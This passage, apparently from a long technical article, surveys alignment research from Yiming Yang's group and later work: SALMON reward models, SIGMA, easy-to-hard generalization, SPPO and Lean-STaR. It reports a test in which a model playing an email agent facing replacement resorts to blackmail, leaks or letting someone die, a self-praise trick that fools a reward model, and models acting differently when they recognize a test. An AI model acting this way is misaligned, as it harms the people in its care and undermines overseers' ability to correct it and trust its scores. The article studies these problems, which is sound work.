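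Sun and colleagues also measured the effect of the new prohibitions. Given principles about helpfulness, the reward model agreed with human raters on 72.1% of pairs from an Anthropic collection. Adding a sentence of self-praise to fool the model cut agreement to 17.3%, but with the prohibitions in its list, agreement on the altered pairs was 89.8%. With the same list, agreement on the unaltered pairs was only 69.8%, presumably because the praise was attached to the worse answers and made them easier to identify. A written rule can stop a known trick, but someone has to notice the trick first, and the researchers found these three by reading the model's output.

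They applied the whole procedure to Meta's LLaMA-2-70b and called the result Dromedary-2. Meta's own LLaMA-2-Chat, made from the same base model with RLHF, is the natural comparison:

| Test | Dromedary-2 before SALMON | Dromedary-2 | LLaMA-2-Chat | ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench (conversation, GPT-4's rating out of 10) | 6.91 | 7.37 | 6.88 | 7.94 |
| AlpacaEval (% of wins against Text-Davinci-003, judged by GPT-4) | – | 88.3 | 92.7 | 89.4 |
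| TruthfulQA (share truthful and informative) | 0.75 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| HumanEval (% of programming problems solved) | – | 40.6 | 35.0 | 72.2 |

SELF-ALIGN alone was enough to match LLaMA-2-Chat on MT-Bench, and SALMON added almost half a point. On AlpacaEval, LLaMA-2-Chat stayed ahead.

### How minimal was the supervision?

Sun and colleagues report building Dromedary-2 with six worked examples, 31 principles and no human preference ratings. The last figure is misleading, because the reward model trained on 160,000 human comparisons published by Anthropic, and as many from a Stanford collection, before it learned from synthetic ones. Reusing this data saved the work of gathering new ratings. On helpfulness pairs from the same Anthropic collection, the reward model already agreed with human raters 71.8% of the time before the synthetic training. The finished model, given principles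 about helpfulness, reached 72.1%. The synthetic data therefore made the reward model steerable but added almost no accuracy on this test.

Dromedary-2 also used about 150,000 prompts from existing collections and no longer generated its own. The prompts included 90,000 that people had typed to ChatGPT and then shared. The sixth worked example came from the Vicuna project's software.

The base model, LLaMA-2-70b, scored 0.86 on the HHH evaluation before any alignment, 0.01 below ChatGPT. After Sun and colleagues trained it with SALMON under three different sets of principles, the overall scores were 0.84, 0.84 and 0.88. The set on harmlessness raised the harmlessness score from 0.91 to 0.93, again a difference of about one question. So the base model could already recognize most of the better answers, but it needed training to write them by default. It had learned to recognize them from an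 enormous amount of human writing, which counts of annotations don't include.

Sun and colleagues brainstormed the original 16 principles, drawing on Constitutional AI, Microsoft's Bing chatbot and recent research. That research included a paper by Sun, Yang and others on having models recite relevant passages before answering. The paper is a source of principle 8, the likely cause of the problem in the New York answer. Sun and colleagues did not test what happens when a principle is removed, leaving that to future work, and they called for ethicists and other communities to help write better principles. RLHF has a similar problem, since 40 contractors don't represent the public either. Still, anyone can read 31 principles and object to one, which, as Bai and colleagues point out, nobody can do with tens of thousands of ratings.

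The judging is probably the weakest part of the method. When Sun and colleagues had Dromedary-2, before reinforcement learning, choose the more harmless of two answers, its choices matched those of human raters 54.3% of the time, where chance would give 50%. For helpfulness, the figure was 68.4%. They acknowledged that such a judge sometimes misses the more helpful answer, and compensated with a fixed bonus for length. On ordinary questions, the bonus is 5 times the answer's length in tokens divided by 1,024, so a 512-token answer gains 2.5 points. On reasoning questions, longer answers lose points instead.

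They justified this by saying that users and well-trained chatbots prefer longer answers. GPT-4, which judges the answers on MT-Bench, is one of those chatbots, so some of Dromedary-2's improvement there may come from its longer answers. Neither paper includes a human evaluation of the finished model. In Self-Refine, Madaan and colleagues had compared GPT-4's preferences with people's and reported a correlation of 68% to 82%, depending on the task. That is good enough to detect a large difference between two chatbots, but half a point on MT-Bench is not large. The programming result is more reliable because running a program shows whether it works.

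### SIGMA and other later work

Developers now often train models to follow a long document of written principles, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude or OpenAI's Model Spec. In *SIGMA*, an October 2026 paper from Apple and Johns Hopkins University, Zhang, Palaskar and colleagues ask whether a model can do this training with no other outside supervision. The paper cites SELF-ALIGN and SALMON as earlier work on written principles but does not build on them directly or test against them. Its comparisons are with Constitutional AI and Deliberative Alignment, a method from December 2024 that trains a model to reason about a safety specification.

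The procedure is still recognizably similar. The model, Qwen 3.6-27B, writes its own training prompts, answers them with the principles included in its input, and then trains on the answers with the principles removed. SIGMA puts much more work into the prompts. The model writes them in pairs that differ in one decisive fact, such as whether an agent has proper authorization, and adds a checklist for grading each answer. It then checks its own tasks and rejects those that are inconsistent or too easy. This produced 14,274 prompts. The model wrote 16 answers to each, and the best by its own grading became training data.

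One test casts the model as an email agent about to be replaced and measures how often it resorts to blackmail, leaks or letting someone die. SIGMA lowered the rate from 79.1% to 3.8%, while Deliberative Alignment, trained on simpler prompts that the same model had written, lowered it to 11.6%. SELF-ALIGN had deleted the model's "internal thoughts" before fine-tuning, but SIGMA keeps the reasoning in the training data. The reasoning appears to matter a lot, since the SIGMA-trained model's rate rose to 38.4% with reasoning switched off.

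Zhang and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning with the general principles as the only reward, which is close to what SALMON does. On another test, compliance with harmful requests rose slightly, from 22.6 to 26.7, but it fell to 14.9 when they combined the principles with the checklists. General principles may be too vague to serve as a reward on their own, at least when the model being trained is also the judge.

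Rather than starting from scratch, SIGMA uses Qwen 3.6-27B, which had already been through post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. The method relies on the reasoning skills the model acquired there. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the training amplifies the model's own interpretation of the principles, along with any flaws in the principles themselves, and that models may behave differently when they recognize a test.

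## Supervision from easy problems and work on agents, 2024 to 2026

SELF-ALIGN and SALMON reduced human supervision, but people could still read the models' answers and judge most of them. Scalable oversight concerns tasks where they can't, such as writing a proof too long for anyone to check by hand. People can't write good demonstrations or give reliable ratings for such tasks.

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (2024), Sun, Yu and colleagues asked whether a model that people supervise only on easy tasks can do well on hard ones. Zhiqing Sun and Longhui Yu of Peking University are joint first authors, and Yang is one of three senior authors. A grant from OpenAI's Superalignment programme, which concerned AI systems more capable than people, helped fund the work. In a related idea, weak-to-strong generalization, a stronger model learns from a weak model's labels for hard tasks, which contain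 many mistakes. The labels in the easy-to-hard setting are good but only cover tasks up to a certain difficulty.

### A reward model trained on easy problems

The method relies on solutions being easier to check than to find. Finding the factors of 8,633 by hand takes a while, but checking that 89 × 97 = 8,633 takes one multiplication. Many steps in a solution to a hard problem are also no harder than the steps in a solution to an easy problem. A model that has learned to spot bad steps in easy solutions may therefore spot them in solutions it could not have written.

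Sun and Yu's team tested this on MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems in five levels of difficulty. Levels 1 to 3 counted as easy and came with worked solutions and answers, while levels 4 and 5 counted as hard and came with only the questions. The test set, MATH500, has 500 problems from all five levels, and the reported percentages imply that 238 were easy and 262 hard. The models were versions of Llemma, a language model for mathematics, with 7 and 34 billion parameters.

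The team trained three kinds of reward model. An outcome reward model learns whether a solution reaches the right answer. A process reward model learns whether each step is correct. The third kind learns from both sorts of label. The team measured the accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter versions on balanced samples, where guessing would score about 50%:

| Reward model | Accuracy on steps (%) | Accuracy on whole solutions (%) |
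|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 64.3 | 71.7 |
| Process | 80.4 | 63.5 |
| Combined | 79.8 | 74.4 |

### Weighted votes

One way to use a reward model is re-ranking, which leaves the solver unchanged. The solver writes many solutions to a problem and the reward model scores them. The program can then pick the single best solution or hold a weighted vote, which worked better here. In a weighted vote, the total for a final answer a is

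score(a) = Σ r(s), over all solutions s that end in a

where r(s) is the product of the scores for the steps in s. Three steps with scores of 0.9 give 0.73. If the last step scores only 0.1, the product drops to 0.08, so one bad step can sink a solution.

In one test problem, a robot takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre and 90 seconds to travel the length of a hallway at the same speed, so the hallway is 10 metres long. In many of its solutions, the solver mixed up seconds and hours, divided 90 by 2.5, and got 36.

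| Answer | Number of solutions | Total score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | 139 | 11.3 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 99 | 23.7 | 0.24 |

A simple majority vote picks 36 and the weighted vote picks 10. The weighted vote uses the same arithmetic as Yang's 1994 Expert Network, with reward scores in place of similarities.

The larger Llemma, fine-tuned on easy problems only, solved 24.8% of MATH500 with one solution per problem. A majority vote among 256 solutions raised this to 46.0%, and a weighted vote among 1,024 reached 52.5%. The larger number of solutions may explain part of the last gain, but weighted voting also beat majority voting with equal numbers of solutions, and its advantage was greater on hard problems. Re-ranking couldn't help with many level 5 problems, because even a very large batch of solutions contained no correct one.

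The team found a similar effect in programming. They trained a 34-billion-parameter model and its reward model on introductory problems. The model solved 18 of 300 interview-level problems when it wrote a single program for each, and 32 when the reward model chose the best of 16. On competition problems, the score rose from one in 100 to three in 100.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning changes the solver itself, so that one solution per problem is enough. For easy problems the reward included a check of the final answer. For hard ones it came only from the reward model. These are the results for the smaller Llemma:

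| Training | Easy (%) | Hard (%) | All (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on easy solutions | 44.1 | 14.9 | 28.8 |
| Then reinforcement learning on easy problems, final answers only | 50.8 | 15.3 | 32.2 |
| Or on all problems, with the reward model and easy answers | 53.8 | 16.0 | 34.0 |
| Or on all problems, with final answers to all of them | 50.8 | 13.4 | 31.2 |

The previous best result from reinforcement learning was 33.0%, with supervision on problems at every level of difficulty. Sun and colleagues' model beat it by five problems out of 500, and they stress that it did so with supervision on easy problems only.

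The percentages also do not show that most of the improvement was on easy problems. The best model solved 26 more problems than the fine-tuned one, and 23 of those were easy. With a different collection of training solutions as the starting point, the model trained by reinforcement learning solved 48 more problems, including 41 easy ones. Practising on the hard questions may not have been necessary. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers, gave exactly the same three scores as the best model when the team applied it repeatedly to easy questions alone.

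Surprisingly, the last row of the table shows that supplying the correct answers to the hard problems left the solver worse at them than before, perhaps because a solver that rarely succeeds gets little reward to learn from. This model was therefore not held back by a lack of hard supervision, so the experiment is a weak test of whether easy supervision can replace it. The main evidence for easy-to-hard generalization comes from the re-ranking results.

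### School problems and superhuman tasks

Sun and colleagues compare the hard problems, which came without answers, to the Millennium Prize Problems, a list of open questions in mathematics. The comparison is loose, because a level 5 problem uses much the same algebra as a level 2 problem, with more steps or a less obvious first step. The reward models transferred best to algebra and precalculus and worst to counting and probability, so transfer may depend on how closely the hard steps resemble the easy ones. A task beyond human ability could need steps unlike any that people have labelled.

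Researchers working on such a task would also have no answer key for checking when the reward model had started to fail. Sun and colleagues used one to decide when to stop training, measuring accuracy on 500 further problems from all five levels, so their training did involve some supervision on hard problems.

The "human" demonstrations were also simulated. GPT-4 and ChatGPT, which had not been limited to easy mathematics, wrote the example solutions. People labelled the steps for the 52.5% re-ranking result, but a program estimated the step labels for the 34.0% result. The re-ranking results are fair evidence that a reward model stays useful on problems a level or two harder than those it was trained on. They don't show how much further this extends, and current models score far higher.

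### Self-play

Ordinary RLHF gives each answer a single score, so if people prefer A to B and B to C, the reward model has to rank A above C. But someone might choose A over B for accuracy, B over C for clarity and C over A for brevity. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2024) does not use such a score. Yue Wu, Zhiqing Sun and Huizhuo Yuan contributed equally, and Yang is fifth of six authors. All but Sun and Yang were at the University of California, Los Angeles.

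Their method, SPPO, treats alignment as a game between two language models. Both answer the same prompt, and a preference model estimates the probability that one answer beats the other. The aim is to find

max over π, min over π′ of P(π beats π′)

where π and π′ are the two players. At the solution, a Nash equilibrium, the model wins at least half the time on average against any opponent. If the preferences among A, B and C are as circular as in rock, paper, scissors, and equally strong, the best the model can do is give each answer a third of the time.

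SPPO approaches the equilibrium in rounds. In each round the model writes five answers to every prompt and the preference model compares them with one another. The ideal update is

πₜ₊₁(y|x) ∝ πₜ(y|x) · exp(η P(y beats πₜ | x))

where η controls the size of the change. The practical version tries to multiply the probability of an answer by exp(η(P − ½)), using only the best and worst of the five. With η = 1, an answer that wins 80% of its comparisons becomes 1.35 times as likely, and one that wins 20% becomes 0.74 times as likely. An answer that wins half of them stays where it is. DPO sets a target only for the gap between two answers, and it can meet that target by making the loser less likely while barely changing the winner.

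The new supervision consisted of about 60,000 prompts. The preference model, PairRM, has only 0.4 billion parameters and had already been trained on human comparisons. The main test was AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, prefers a model's answers to its own. Mistral-7B's win rate, adjusted for the judge's bias toward long answers, rose from 17.1% to 24.8%, 26.9% and 28.5% over three rounds of SPPO. Repeated DPO peaked at 24.2% in the second round and then fell. Llama-3-8B went from 22.9% to 38.8% with SPPO.

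Scores on other tests changed much less. On MT-Bench, Mistral-7B's score fell from 7.51 to 7.21 after one round and finished at 7.59. Its average on six standard tests of knowledge and reasoning rose from 65.7 to 66.8 over two rounds, then fell to 66.4 in the third. Yue Wu and colleagues acknowledge that training towards a preference model may not improve general ability and can reduce it.

A follow-up paper, *S-SPPO* (2026), identifies another weakness. The preference model sometimes strongly favors one of two answers that mean almost the same thing, and the language model gets worse as it learns from this noise. *S-SPPO* proposes a correction that accounts for similarity in meaning, which reached a length-adjusted win rate of 47.5%.

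### What repeated training can cost

In SPPO, as in many methods of this period, a model trains on its own answers for several rounds. Wu, Li and Liu (2024), in *Progress or Regress?*, examined what else changes during such training as scores rise. They tested fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers, DPO on pairs of correct and incorrect answers, and a mixture that alternated the two, but not SPPO. They used mathematics, programming and common-sense tasks, all with known answers.

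Accuracy generally rose and then levelled off after four or five rounds. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, Mistral-7B improved from 61.8% to between 68.9% and 72.8%, depending on the method. Ting Wu and colleagues then tested the version from before the repeated training on the problems that Mistral-7B had newly learned to solve. With up to 64 attempts per problem, the older version solved nearly all of them. The extra rounds had mostly made the model better at solving on the first try problems it could already solve with more attempts.

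Its answers also became less varied in wording, meaning and the equations they used under all three methods. This finding seems the most likely to apply to SPPO too. *S-SPPO* also warns that alignment training often makes models repetitive, and part of its correction is meant to prevent this.

The evidence on generalization is more mixed than the paper's abstract suggests. After training on GSM8K, Mistral-7B got worse at algebra problems from MATH under two of the methods but better under repeated DPO, the closest of the three to SPPO. Ting Wu and colleagues discount that improvement because the gap between the easiest and hardest levels widened. They define the gap as the difference between the two scores divided by the score on the easiest level. If the easiest level rises from 50% to 60% and the hardest from 10% to 11%, the gap grows from 80% to about 82% even though the model improved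 on both. A wider gap therefore doesn't show that the model got worse at hard problems, though it is consistent with the easy-to-hard experiments, where reinforcement learning helped mainly with easy problems.

### Lean-STaR and automatic checking

A computer can check each step of a proof written in the language Lean, which offers an alternative to reward models in mathematics. In *Lean-STaR* (2024), Haohan Lin, Zhiqing Sun, Sean Welleck and Yang trained a language model to write such proofs. Lin, the first author, was a visitor from Tsinghua University.

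A Lean proof is a list of commands called tactics, each of which simplifies what remains to be proved. It leaves out the reasoning that led a person to choose them. Lin and colleagues showed GPT-4 individual steps from human-written proofs, including the next tactic, and had it write a thought that might have led to that tactic. This produced about 52,000 thoughts. They trained a model to write a thought before each tactic, then had it attempt theorems on its own. Lean checked the attempts, and the successful proofs became training data for the next round.

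On miniF2F, a standard set of formal problems, a model trained on tactics alone proved 29.5% with 32 attempts per problem. Adding thoughts raised this to 32.8%, and two rounds of training on its own checked proofs raised it to 34.8%. With a stronger base model, Lean-STaR reached 45.4%, above the previous best of 43.4%. With 64 attempts per problem, it reached 46.3%.

Lean checks the tactics but not the thoughts, so a valid proof can come with a wrong explanation from the model. In one of the published examples, the thought contains an arithmetic mistake, but the proof is still correct because Lean did the calculation itself.

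Checks of this kind have since been routinely used to reward models during training for mathematics and programming, and language models now write Lean proofs far beyond the level of miniF2F. A checker largely removes the problem that Sun and Yu's team set out to solve, since Lean is as reliable on a hard theorem as on an easy one. People still have to make sure that the formal statement matches what they meant. Most of what people want from an assistant, such as sound advice, has no such checker, so evaluating it still depends on human judgement or on models that imitate it.

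### Zhiqing Sun's later career

According to the online encyclopedia IQ Wiki, Zhiqing Sun joined OpenAI in June 2024, defended a Carnegie Mellon thesis on "scalable alignment" in February 2025 and moved to Meta's new superintelligence lab that July. These dates are second-hand. The entry also credits Sun with work on ChatGPT agent and on deep research, a ChatGPT feature that searches the web and compiles reports. OpenAI first released deep research on 2 February 2025 and added it to ChatGPT agent on 17 July, according to its *Introducing deep research* (2025).

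### Agents and optimization

Yang's group has also begun working on agents, programs in which a language model carries out a task over many steps. dblp lists several papers on agents from 2025. Weiwei Sun is first author of one on agents for long tasks and another on training agents to be "proactive and personalized". Sijie Li is first author of one on agents that do machine learning engineering.

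CO-Bench, an April 2025 benchmark with Weiwei Sun as first author, tests how well agents can devise algorithms for combinatorial optimization, which means finding the best of a huge number of combinations, such as the shortest route through a hundred cities. Yang had applied neural networks to such problems since at least 2022, when Ruizhong Qiu, Zhiqing Sun and Yang published a solver called DIMES. Zhiqing Sun and Yang followed it in 2023 with DIFUSCO, which uses diffusion, the technique behind many image generators. In a 2026 journal article, Shengyu Feng, Yang and many co-authors apply optimization to scheduling jobs and placing data on large computing grids.

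Measuring the length of a proposed route is easy, even when finding a short route is hard. Agents and solvers can therefore be scored automatically on these problems, much as Lean checks a prover's proofs, but the score alone doesn't show whether a better route exists.

### The 2024 keynote

Yang described her view of the field in a keynote at the 2024 SIGIR conference, "Representation Learning and Information Retrieval". The main question in the abstract is how best to represent words, documents and queries. Early search systems treated words as independent for simplicity and speed, which Yang calls "clearly sub-optimal from a semantic point of view". Neural networks then made it possible to represent a word in its context. Near the end of the abstract, Yang lists Self-Refine and principle-driven self-alignment among her recent work on the new challenges that followed.

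Her research interests in the accompanying biography include self-alignment, retrieval for language models, optimization and large models for science. Both texts treat alignment as a technical subject and do not discuss the risks of AI or its regulation. In a brief statement in the easy-to-hard paper, all seven authors warn that systems operating beyond human supervision raise concerns about transparency, accountability and misuse. They call for safeguards but propose none in particular.
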